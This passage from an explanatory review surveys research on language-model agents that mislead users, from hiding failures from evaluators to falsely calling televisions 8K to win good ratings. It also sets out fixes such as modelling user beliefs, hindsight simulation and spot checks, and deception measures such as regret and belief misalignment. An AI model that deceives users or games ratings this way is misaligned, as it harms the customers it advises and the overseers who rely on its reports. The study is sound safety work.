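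Γ sums the discounted rewards of the states in a trajectory to give its return. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that state rewards can produce. A change in ker B causes a problem only if it is also in im Γ, because the learner considers only returns built from state rewards. Here, owning an 8K set and owning another set are separate states with separate rewards, so any k is possible.

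### When the choices are enough

Suppose some customers read the specification table before the agent acts. They know which set is on offer, so their choices between ordering it and ordering nothing reveal that an order for an 8K set is worth 1 and an order for any other set is worth −1. Because returns add up state by state, owning an 8K set contributes the same reward whether or not the customer read the table. So k must be zero for the other customers too, which removes the ambiguity.

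This depends on both groups wanting the same thing. If customers who read specification tables care more about resolution than other customers do, their choices are a poor guide to what the others want. A developer could add the difference to the state, but then k would again be unknown for customers who hadn't read the table.

Noisy observations can be much less of a problem than missing ones. Suppose every customer tests the set with the phone app from earlier, which leaves them with a belief of 0.71 after "8K" and 0.07 after "not 8K". The developer now has two equations,

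0.71x + 0.29y = 0.42 and 0.07x + 0.93y = −0.86,

and the only solution is x = 1 and y = −1. So the choices of customers who are never certain about the resolution can still reveal exactly how much they value it.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Bayesian user who thinks every trajectory is possible and whose observations are the true trajectory with noise added. The choices then determine the return even if the developer doesn't know what the user saw on each occasion. The result excludes some special kinds of noise. Their counterexample has three states, and the third produces each observation at the average of the rates for the other two. Enough observations of the same state would identify it, but choices made after single observations don't determine the three returns.

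### A test in four cases

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on their two software-installation examples, in which a user judges an agent from a log. They gave the learner the exact beliefs of a simulated user and the user's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. They then computed the best policy for the rewards the learner inferred.

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | With the user's belief included | Best policy |
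|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time; user puts a hidden failure at 50% | Hides failures | Hides failures | Logs failures |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time; user puts a hidden failure at 90% | Tries CUDA and logs failures | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time; user puts a silent success at 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |
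| NumPy installs 50% of the time; user puts a silent success at 10% | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |

The corrected learner found the best policy in three cases out of four, but only two of these support the theory. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the choices. It could give a very high value to success with error messages suppressed, which would give the agent a reason to suppress them even with a correct model of the user. This explains the failure in the first case. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

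The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though skipping the installation and silently succeeding produce the same log. The user can compare an agent that stops at once with one that visibly fails to install NumPy, so the developer learns that a failed attempt loses one point. A visible failure after Python is installed must therefore be worth one point less than stopping there, which gives the value of stopping. The developer can then work out the value of a silent success from the value the user assigns to the shared log. For example, if the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the log hides a success and values the log at 0.5 more than stopping, a success must be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

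The user may still give the corrected agent a poor rating. Not counting the value of Python, default logging in the last case is worth 2 on average but looks worth −0.25 to the user. A developer therefore can't use a rise in ratings to test whether the correction has worked.

### Small errors in the assumed belief

No developer will know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 limits the damage when there is no ambiguity and the error in B has a size of at most ρ, for small enough ρ. If the learner chooses the return G̃ that comes closest to explaining the user's feedback under the slightly wrong belief, then

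‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q(X, Y), with Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1).

Y measures how strongly changes in the return can affect what the user's choices reveal. X is large when some change in the return hardly affects the choices, which makes the feedback nearly ambiguous. Lang and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the error in any policy's expected return. The expected return of the policy that looks best under G̃ is therefore below that of the best policy by at most twice this limit.

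The NumPy example shows why the developer's assumption about the user's beliefs matters. The agent should prefer default to verbose logging if a silent success is worth more than 4, the value of a success with a verbose log. Suppose the user gives a silent success a 10% probability, but the developer assumes the user gives it 15%. The learner then infers that a silent success is worth 0.5 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3, and the agent returns to verbose logging. Any assumption above 12.5% has this effect.

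If the user assigns a 90% probability to a silent success, the log looks worth 4.5 more than stopping. The learner then infers a value of at least 4.5 whatever the developer assumes, and the agent chooses correctly. The correction is fragile with the suspicious user because the possibility of silent success barely affects that user's choices.

The larger problem is obtaining even an approximate B, because people's beliefs differ and B must include a probability for every trajectory after every observation sequence. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

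### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. A feature is a high-level property of a trajectory, such as whether the customer ends up with an 8K set. Let λ_f(τ) be how strongly feature f is present in trajectory τ, ε_f(ω) how strongly the user believes it to be present after seeing ω, and R_f how much the user values it. The true return and the return the user sees are then

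G(τ) = Σ λ_f(τ) × R_f and G_obs(ω) = Σ ε_f(ω) × R_f,

where both sums run over the features. If the developer knows λ and ε, the user's feedback can reveal R, and R gives the true return. To keep the theory simple, Lang and Forré mostly assume that the user reports G_obs directly as a number. They treat choices between pairs in an appendix.

Suppose a customer gains 2 points from 8K resolution and loses 1 for every $1,000 spent. After one conversation, the customer puts the probability of 8K at 0.9, expects to pay $1,500 and reports a value of 0.3. After another, the customer puts it at 0.3, expects to pay $1,000 and reports −0.4. A developer who knows these beliefs can solve

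0.9R₁ + 1.5R₂ = 0.3 and 0.3R₁ + 1.0R₂ = −0.4

to recover R₁ = 2 and R₂ = −1. If the first set was not in fact 8K, its true return is −1.5, and training can penalise the agent for a conversation that the customer rated at 0.3.

The two conversations are enough because they left the customer with different combinations of beliefs. Suppose the customer had instead believed 0.6 and $1,000 after the second conversation. Both beliefs would be two thirds of those from the first conversation, so the second report would add no information. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback it explains determines the true return of every trajectory. This holds whenever the features of every trajectory are a weighted combination of the features users believed they saw. It can hold even if users are wrong about every trajectory, as long as their mistaken beliefs vary enough.

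Such a model needs far fewer numbers than a belief over whole trajectories, but the developer still has to know what really happened. For a television, this means checking the specification table. Lang and Forré also give the example of a mathematical proof, where the user may be unable to tell whether the argument is correct. If the developer can't tell either, λ is unknown and the developer cannot use the equations to correct the rating.

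A developer can always write down a model with a single feature, "goodness", but would then have to know in advance how good every trajectory is. Lang and Forré note that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to know than the return it helps to infer.

### When an approximate model covers the true one

Since no one has a list of the features a person uses, Lang and Forré ask when an assumed belief model can be used instead of the true one. An assumed model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of true return and user feedback that the true model allows. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that a model that is both covering and complete can replace the true one when inferring the return.

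Their Theorem 3.5 describes covering as a translation between features. Suppose the developer's model contains resolution and contrast, while the customer thinks only about whether a set is "good for films". The developer's model covers the customer's if "good for films" is a fixed weighted sum of resolution and contrast, and the customer's belief about it is the same weighted sum of the beliefs in the developer's model. The developer doesn't need to know the weights or that the customer thinks in these terms. The translation fails if "good for films" also depends on sound quality, which the developer's model doesn't represent.

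A longer list of features makes covering easier but completeness harder, because the same feedback has to determine more values. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of unknowns. For instance, if customers don't care whether a shop lists a set as option A or option B, the developer can require both positions to have the same value. Lang and Forré analyse such an example, in which the assumed rewards respect a symmetry in the user's features.

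To find a long enough list of features, Lang and Forré propose adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features that people can interpret. If a similar linear map led to the features users have in mind, a belief model built from the internal activity might cover the users' belief models. They call this proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. The proposal also needs an estimate of how each observation changes the user's beliefs, which the features alone do not provide.

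### Asking after the outcome

Suppose a shop waits until the television has arrived before asking the customer for a rating. It no longer needs to know what the customer believed during the conversation, because the customer can now see the result. Liang and colleagues formalise the difference with two values. Let EU(s, z) be the user's expected reward if the true state at the end of the conversation is s and the user's internal state, including their belief, is z. Then

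foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z), and

hindsight value = Σ P_W(s) × EU(s, z).

Here b is the user's belief, and P_W is the probability distribution given by a world model, a simulator that predicts what happens next. The agent can affect the foresight value in two ways, because z determines both what the user does and how likely the user thinks each outcome is. In the hindsight value, z determines only what the user does, provided the simulator is not given what the agent said.

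For example, suppose a TV is not 8K, and the agent's false claim raises the customer's probability that it is from 0.3 to 0.9. The customer buys it, and the foresight value rises from 0 to 0.8. If the simulator knows the resolution, the hindsight value falls from 0 to −1. Under hindsight, the agent gains nothing by making the customer more optimistic unless this leads to a better purchase.

Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting customers make bad purchases to train an agent is ethically doubtful. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, the user decides what to buy, the simulator supplies the outcome, and an evaluator who has seen that outcome gives feedback. Training is otherwise the same as in RLHF. Because the evaluator also remembers the conversation, an agent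 that made a good impression might still get a slightly better rating than the outcome alone would justify.

Some consequences take longer to appear than others, so Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational evaluator sees N steps beyond the conversation, and each reward lies between r_min and r_max. The probability of preferring one course of events to another then lies in the range

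σ(β(difference in true return ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ))).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible error in the return difference is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. One step is enough for the television buyer, who gets the whole reward when the set arrives. The theorem assumes the evaluator sees those N steps correctly, so it addresses short-sightedness but not errors in the simulated outcome.

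### What the simulator has to know

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful because its errors don't depend on what the agent tells the user. This is true of errors that are equally likely for every television, but not of every kind of ignorance. The table gives the average simulated reward per visit for three agents, assuming that 30% of sets are 8K and the customer believes whatever the agent says.

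| What the simulator knows | Agent always says "8K" | Agent reports the table | Agent always says "not 8K" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution of each set | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The resolution, with a 15% chance of misreading it | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Only that 30% of sets are 8K | −0.40 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Nothing about the set, and it assumes that 60% are 8K | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |

Random misreadings weaken the training signal, but honesty still scores best. If the simulator has only the overall proportion, it predicts a loss of 0.4 from every purchase, so the agent learns to talk every customer out of buying. If its estimates are also too optimistic, the agent learns to call every set 8K, just as it would with immediate ratings. In both cases, the agent learns to produce the purchasing decisions that the simulator wrongly scores highest, without influencing the simulator itself.

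A shop can avoid this by giving the simulator the specification table. A coding agent has a harder task, because predicting what will happen when someone uses a program requires knowing whether the program works, which may be what the user couldn't check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

### Experiments with simulated customers

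Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings where a chatbot advises a customer: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting has three options whose features only the chatbot can see, as in the marketplace described earlier.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. For each setting, it compared pairs of conversations with two chatbots to produce 10,000 training examples. With immediate feedback, it judged each pair straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it also saw the outcome of its own purchase before judging. The main results are for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and true utility follows the price rule from the television example.

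| Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers gave it nearly perfect ratings even though they would have done much better to leave without buying. True utility fell steadily during this training, so the training itself made the chatbot a worse adviser. PPO did significantly more damage than DPO. With partial hindsight, the gap between rating and utility under PPO shrank from 1.68 to 0.23.

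A utility of 0.18 is still far from good advice. If each feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, about 70% of visits offer at least one suitable option, so a perfect adviser would score about 0.7. Replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12, a small drop given the reported spread of about 0.04. So the simulator doesn't have to be more capable than the agent, at least when the outcome depends only on whether a product has a listed feature.

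In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest 8K television. The table listed 8K sets at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third set at $1,010 with its resolution "not specified". The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed the third set was 8K, and the customer bought it. The one trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

Partial hindsight also has a weakness, because customers learn nothing about the options they didn't buy. Another customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and got the racks they wanted, so the outcome didn't reveal that the chatbot's statement was false. Under the price rule, the purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the full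 information and would expose the cheaper model.

The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on marketplace conversations, then gave it standard tests of truthfulness. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. On TrustLLM's tasks about false information, average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight.

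### A study with 200 people

The simulated customers may not have behaved like real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of two versions of Llama-3-8B before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then kept or returned the product, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

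| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, a person's immediate rating did not correlate significantly with their true utility. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser. The ratings also suggest that a company can be honest without losing much customer satisfaction.

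This is the strongest evidence for collecting feedback in hindsight, but it comes from only ten shopping scenarios. The chatbots' replies were generated in advance, so the ten people who tried each chatbot in a scenario saw much the same behaviour. The study is therefore better evidence of how people react to these replies than of how often the two models mislead customers. It also didn't include the model from before training, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from immediate feedback doing harm and how much from hindsight helping. The participants weren't spending their own money either.

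The study tested people's reactions to the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated judge against people in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 participants each. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten comparisons, a judge that agreed with the majority three quarters of the time would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Taking the majority view also hides disagreement between individuals, who may value outcomes differently.

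All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. A more capable model might give better advice to begin with, or learn subtler ways to please a customer that a simple simulated outcome would not expose. The results show that the method can work on small models when a table contains the answer, but they do not show how well it works without such a table.

### Asking the agent or paying for a closer look

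The agent often already has the information the user is missing, so the user could try asking for it. Lang and colleagues point out that if users could query the agent about everything that affects the reward, their feedback would be closer to feedback from full observation. The developer would then no longer need a model of the user's belief.

However, if the agent has learned to say "8K" about every set because this earns good ratings, it will probably say the same when the customer asks whether it is sure. The user needs access to what the agent has represented about the television, rather than what training has taught it to say. Providing that access is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and others posed in 2021 and which Lang and colleagues described as unsolved in 2024. A solution would avoid the difficulty of modelling the user's beliefs, but it would have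 to find the relevant knowledge inside the agent and translate it into concepts the user understands.

A less ambitious correction is to pay for fuller observation. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements, made with full information, with many cheap ones, and cite Mallen and Belrose on the best balance between them. In the television example, someone could look up the resolution before rating a conversation.

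The share of conversations a developer needs to check depends on how they use the results. Suppose the customer has the trusting speaker model from earlier and values a purchase at 0.78 after hearing "8K". If the set is not 8K, a check shows the purchase is worth −1. When the developer mixes the customer's ratings with those from checks, a false claim scores (1 − f) × 0.78 − f on average, where f is the fraction of conversations checked. The truth scores 0, so a false claim scores below the truth only when f is above 44%. If the developer counts each exposed false claim as −5, checking 14% of conversations is enough.

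Training only on the checked conversations would remove the incentive at any f, but would leave much less data. A developer could also use the checked conversations to find out how far customers' beliefs are from the truth, then correct the unchecked ratings. This would supply some of the information about B that the belief-based correction needs. These schemes all require that the agent can't predict which conversations someone will check, and that the checker can understand what they see. Looking up a resolution takes seconds, but fully checking a coding agent's work could take longer than doing the work by hand.

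## Measuring whether the user was misled

A shop that changes how it trains its agent still has to check whether the agent misleads customers. Immediate ratings are a poor test, so the shop could compare the agent's statements with the specification table and count the false ones. Abdulhai and colleagues, who introduced the communication POMDP, argue that it should measure how the statements affect the listener.

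### What a count of false statements leaves out

An agent can mislead by omission. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot raising money for a charity. The charity has not yet helped 100 children, but when a donor asks for success stories, the chatbot talks about the $50,000 it has raised. An automated judge found no deceptive statement in the conversation. Counting every omission as deception would not work either, since no agent can mention everything it knows.

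True statements can also mislead. In another example, a customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen, and the agent knows the laptop does not have one. The agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel", and the customer ends up believing the screen responds to touch. Similarly, the television buyer concluded from a truthful price of $1,500 alone that a set was probably 8K.

A false statement can make a belief more accurate. For example, a seller might say that a house is big when it is small but has many bedrooms. A buyer may then correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. If the buyer cares mainly about bedrooms, they are now better informed about what matters to them.

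### What the user loses by listening

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by regret, which is what the user loses by acting on the updated belief instead of the prior one. If b₀ is the belief before the conversation, bₜ the belief at step t and rᵁ the user's reward, then

Regret(s) = Σₜ E[rᵁ(s, aᵁₜ) | b₀] − Σₜ E[rᵁ(s, aᵁₜ) | bₜ].

The first sum is what the user would have received without listening, and the second is what they receive after listening. Positive regret means the agent was deceptive, negative regret means it was altruistic, and zero means it was neutral. This order of subtraction follows the verbal definition. The equation in the extended abstract has the opposite sign, which would make harmful agents score below zero.

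The reward can be the task reward, such as +1 for buying an 8K set, or the accuracy of the user's belief. Accuracy could be the negative of the distance between the probability the user gives to the set being 8K and the truth, which is 1 if it is 8K and 0 if it isn't.

The table applies both versions to the television buyer, whose belief that a set is 8K starts at 0.3. Hearing "8K" raises that belief to 0.67, and the buyer buys only after hearing it. The pushy and careful agents from earlier both describe 95% of 8K sets as "8K", but the pushy agent also describes 80% of other sets that way, compared with 20% for the careful agent.

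| Regret | Set is 8K | Set is not 8K | Average, with 30% of sets 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy agent, task reward | −0.95 | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| Pushy agent, belief accuracy | −0.34 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Careful agent, task reward | −0.95 | 0.20 | −0.145 |
| Careful agent, belief accuracy | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

On average, the pushy agent counts as deceptive and the careful one as altruistic. When the set is not 8K, the two versions of regret disagree about the careful agent. It usually leaves out "8K", which correctly lowers the buyer's belief to 0.03, so the buyer's beliefs improve on average. But a buyer who doesn't see "8K" would have left anyway, so being surer doesn't help them, while each time the agent falsely claims "8K", the buyer makes a bad purchase.

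Regret differs from overestimation error, which compares the outcome with what the user expected. A buyer whose belief starts at 0.6 would purchase the set without any advice. If a false claim raises that belief to 0.9, the buyer overestimates the purchase even more, but their task regret is zero because the claim doesn't change what they do.

### Whether benefit in one state excuses harm in another

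The definition gives regret for one state at a time, and averaging over states can hide harm. If 48% of the sets in a shop were 8K and buyers knew this, the pushy agent's average task regret would be 0.52 × 0.80 − 0.48 × 0.95, or about −0.04. The agent would count as altruistic on average even though it made false claims about 80% of the sets that are not 8K.

The average is useful to a buyer who must decide, before knowing anything about the set, whether to consult the agent. But it is a poor defence of the agent, because the false claims do nothing to produce the benefit. An agent that reports the table correctly has a regret of −1 for 8K sets and 0 for others, so it helps slightly more than this agent when the set is 8K and does no harm when it isn't.

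An agent has a better excuse for harm it could not avoid. Suppose the careful agent makes false claims only because the table is wrong about 20% of the sets that are not 8K. It could then avoid those claims only by withholding information that is useful on average. A developer should therefore use the regret in each state to find where an agent does harm, and then check whether the agent could have avoided that harm given what it knew.

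### How well regret matches human judgement

Abdulhai and colleagues compared regret with deception ratings from 50 people. Each person rated how deceptive the speaker was, from 1 to 5, in ten interactions from each of three scenarios, for 1,500 ratings in all. The speaker was selling a house, giving nutrition advice or making small talk with a colleague. The researchers used their model to choose what the speaker would communicate, then had a language model put it into ordinary sentences.

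| Correlation with human ratings | House sale | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in task reward | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Regret in belief accuracy | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In the house sale, belief accuracy alone predicted people's ratings almost as well as the combined measure, so people seem to have judged deception more by what the listener came to believe than by what the listener lost. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in ratings, but the 0.37 for nutrition accounts for only 14%. The researchers suggest that people found it harder to judge deception when it was unclear how the listener would interpret a message.

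The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favours regret because the researchers used regression to fit the weights of the combined measure but made no such adjustment to GPT-4. Even so, regret in belief accuracy alone beat GPT-4 in all three scenarios. Meta's LLaMA and Google's Bard did worse still, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. All three models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge deception.

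### Belief misalignment

Calculating regret requires a known prior, a speaker model and a reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to free conversation with a measure called belief misalignment. They describe the world by k facts, φ₁ to φₖ, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. If bₜ(i) is the listener's belief in fact i after t of the agent's n messages, then

misalignment = [Σᵢ |φᵢ − bₙ(i)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − b₀(i)|] ÷ n.

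The score is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of messages. Another language model reads the conversation and estimates the beliefs. In one example, a house buyer starts with two wrong beliefs out of five, and an honest seller corrects both in a three-message conversation, so the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.67.

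Dividing by n makes the score depend on how many messages the agent sends. An agent that creates one false belief in two messages scores 0.5, but would score 0.1 if it added eight messages that changed nothing. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that long interactions can contain "chains of deception" that single-turn evaluations do not detect. An average per message could give such a chain a low score.

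Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues generated about 24,500 conversations between language models in four tasks:

- a seller tries to persuade a buyer to attend a house showing
- a nutritionist advises a patient on having more energy
- a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus
- two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently, in a game called Deal or No Deal

They then compared five measures with the ratings of 20 people, using 15 conversations from each task.

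| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a model judges deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | A model's average rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a model judges false | 0.61 |
| "Deceptive regret" | Average change in belief per message, in either direction | 0.74 |
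| Belief misalignment | Movement away from the truth, per message | 0.79 |

"Deceptive regret" measures only how much beliefs change, so despite its name it is not the regret defined in 2024. The honest house seller therefore gets a high score for correcting the buyer. Oddly, the measure matched human ratings almost as well as belief misalignment did. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of the top measures is uncertain.

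### How much the models misled their listeners

The next table gives the average belief misalignment for each model when its instructions did not mention honesty or deception. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

| Model | House showing | Nutrition | Charity | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
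| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The overall average of 0.41 does not mean that the models deceived their listeners 41% of the time. In the house task, raw scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers linearly rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1, a listener whose beliefs got neither better nor worse would score 0.67. Every model in the house column would then have left buyers about as well informed as before, or better.

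The paper's abstract gives a rate of 26% of turns, which matches the average deception count in the four tasks. It also gives 43% for models trained with RLHF, but in the table the six instruction-tuned models average 0.41, and the two base models, which have had no such training, average 0.43. *Deception in Dialogue*, which appears to be a later version of the same work, repeats both percentages.

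Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks but often increases it in strategic ones. The house task supports the claim about strategic tasks, since the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger. Deal or No Deal does not support it, because the smaller model's score fell by half and the larger model's stayed at 0.31.

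Any measure of deception should rise when the agent is told to lie. Across eight models and four tasks, the score rose in 19 of 32 combinations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the house task, it was 0.47 when the model was told to lie and 0.75 when it was told to be honest. The researchers suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that asking for honesty may backfire. The scores could also be unreliable, since language models played the listener and estimated its beliefs.

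### Training an agent to score well

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues also penalized belief misalignment in training. They had Llama-3.1-8B play the house seller through whole conversations and rewarded it at the end of each one. The table includes some of the methods they compared, one of which, supervised training on filtered conversations, uses no reinforcement learning.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
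|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3-70B-Instruct, with instructions to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Supervised training on example conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.11, which the researchers call a 77.6% reduction in deception. The percentage has little meaning because a score of 0 doesn't mean no deception, but the fall is large compared with the differences between untrained models. They also say that performance did not drop significantly, although the task reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss is expected if the seller had been earning reward from misled buyers. Training on filtered conversations achieved more than half of the improvement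 with almost no loss of reward, which makes it an option for a developer who can't accept the larger loss.

The test used the same measure as the training, so a seller could have learned to inform buyers better, or to write messages from which the language model estimates more accurate beliefs. Asking people to talk to both sellers and report what they believe would help separate these explanations.

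### The choice of baseline

Regret and belief misalignment both compare the user's final belief with their initial one, so an agent that leaves a false belief unchanged scores zero. For example, the buyer who has read a wrong sign puts the probability that the set is 8K at 0.9. If the agent talks only about delivery, the buyer purchases a set that is not 8K and loses 1, as they would have without the agent. An agent that reported the table would have left the buyer one point better off.

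The charity conversation has the same problem. According to the model that estimated the donor's beliefs, the donor thought from the start that the charity had helped 100 children. The chatbot's omission didn't change that belief, so it added nothing to the raw score of 0.25. The whole score came from two other errors the donor supposedly held by the end: doubting that the charity would build a kitchen in Kenya, which the chatbot had described at length, and believing that the charity was new and had high administrative costs. Both errors make the charity look worse. The measure therefore flagged the conversation for reasons other than the omission that made it misleading.

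Using an honest report as the baseline would fix this. The careful television agent, which gains the buyer 0.145 compared with no advice, leaves them 0.155 worse off than a full report would. The honest baseline is stricter, and the developer has to decide what the agent should have mentioned. That is easy for one television with one relevant feature, but harder for a coding agent that has read hundreds of files. A developer can report both figures, since the comparison with no advice shows whether the user should consult the agent at all, and the comparison with a full report shows how much better the agent could be.

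### Intent and harmless errors

Neither measure depends on why the agent misled the user. An agent that misreads the table has the same regret as one that lies equally often, and a lie that nobody believes may have no regret. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues describe a long dispute among philosophers. Some hold that deception must be intentional, while others count any act that causes a false belief or even allows one to continue. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates the cases by calling misleading output "behavioral deception" when it comes from training or statistical regularities rather than pursuit of a goal.

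The distinction makes no difference to the customer who took home the wrong television, but the developer needs it to decide whether to correct the table or retrain the agent. Regret is therefore a reasonable measure of harm, but showing that the agent lied requires more evidence about what it knew.

Harmless errors are a separate difficulty. Abdulhai and colleagues ask whether an agent is deceptive if the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but the ones that matter for the task improve. For instance, an agent might correctly convince the television buyer that a set is 8K, which moves that belief 0.7 closer to the truth, but also move the buyer's beliefs about the stand, the remote control and the number of sockets each 0.3 further from the truth. Total belief error then rises by 0.2, so belief misalignment counts this as misleading, although the buyer gains a full point.

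Weighting each fact by how much it affects the user's decision would remove most such cases, but a developer would then need to know what each user cares about. Task reward does this weighting automatically, but it ignores a false belief that has not yet affected a choice. Such a belief might matter later, for example if the buyer recommends the set to a friend who needs more sockets.

### How far simulated listeners match people

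The scores for these models depend on language models that play the listener. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether such models can simulate how people change their opinions. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinion on three topics, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each person then read three Reddit comments on the topic and gave their opinion again. Six language models each simulated every participant, using that person's initial opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality traits.

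Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction. Their predictions for individuals were less accurate, with an average error of 0.64 to 0.82 points, compared with 0.90 for the sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with people's rankings.

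These differences matter when a small change in belief can decide a purchase. Suppose a false claim raises the belief of 30% of real buyers from 0.3 to 0.9 and leaves the rest at 0.3, while every simulated buyer's belief rises to 0.48. The average belief is 0.48 in both groups, so belief misalignment is the same. But 30% of the real buyers purchase the wrong set, and none of the simulated ones do.

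The models needed the participants' initial opinions. When they had to guess these from the other details, all six produced significantly biased final opinions. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which errors in one round become the starting point for the next. This is a concern for belief misalignment, which depends on the listener's belief at the end of a long conversation.

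Wording can also affect simulated listeners more than people. When the opening statement favoured a universal basic income, Gemini-3-Flash's support fell by 0.54 points after reading the comments, but by 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People's support fell by similar amounts in both cases, 0.43 and 0.36.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight language models whether a reply would change the original poster's view. All eight models' answers agreed only slightly with what people had reported. This task is harder than Pohl and colleagues' in one respect, since the models had to predict how a single argument would affect someone, with only a post as information about that person.

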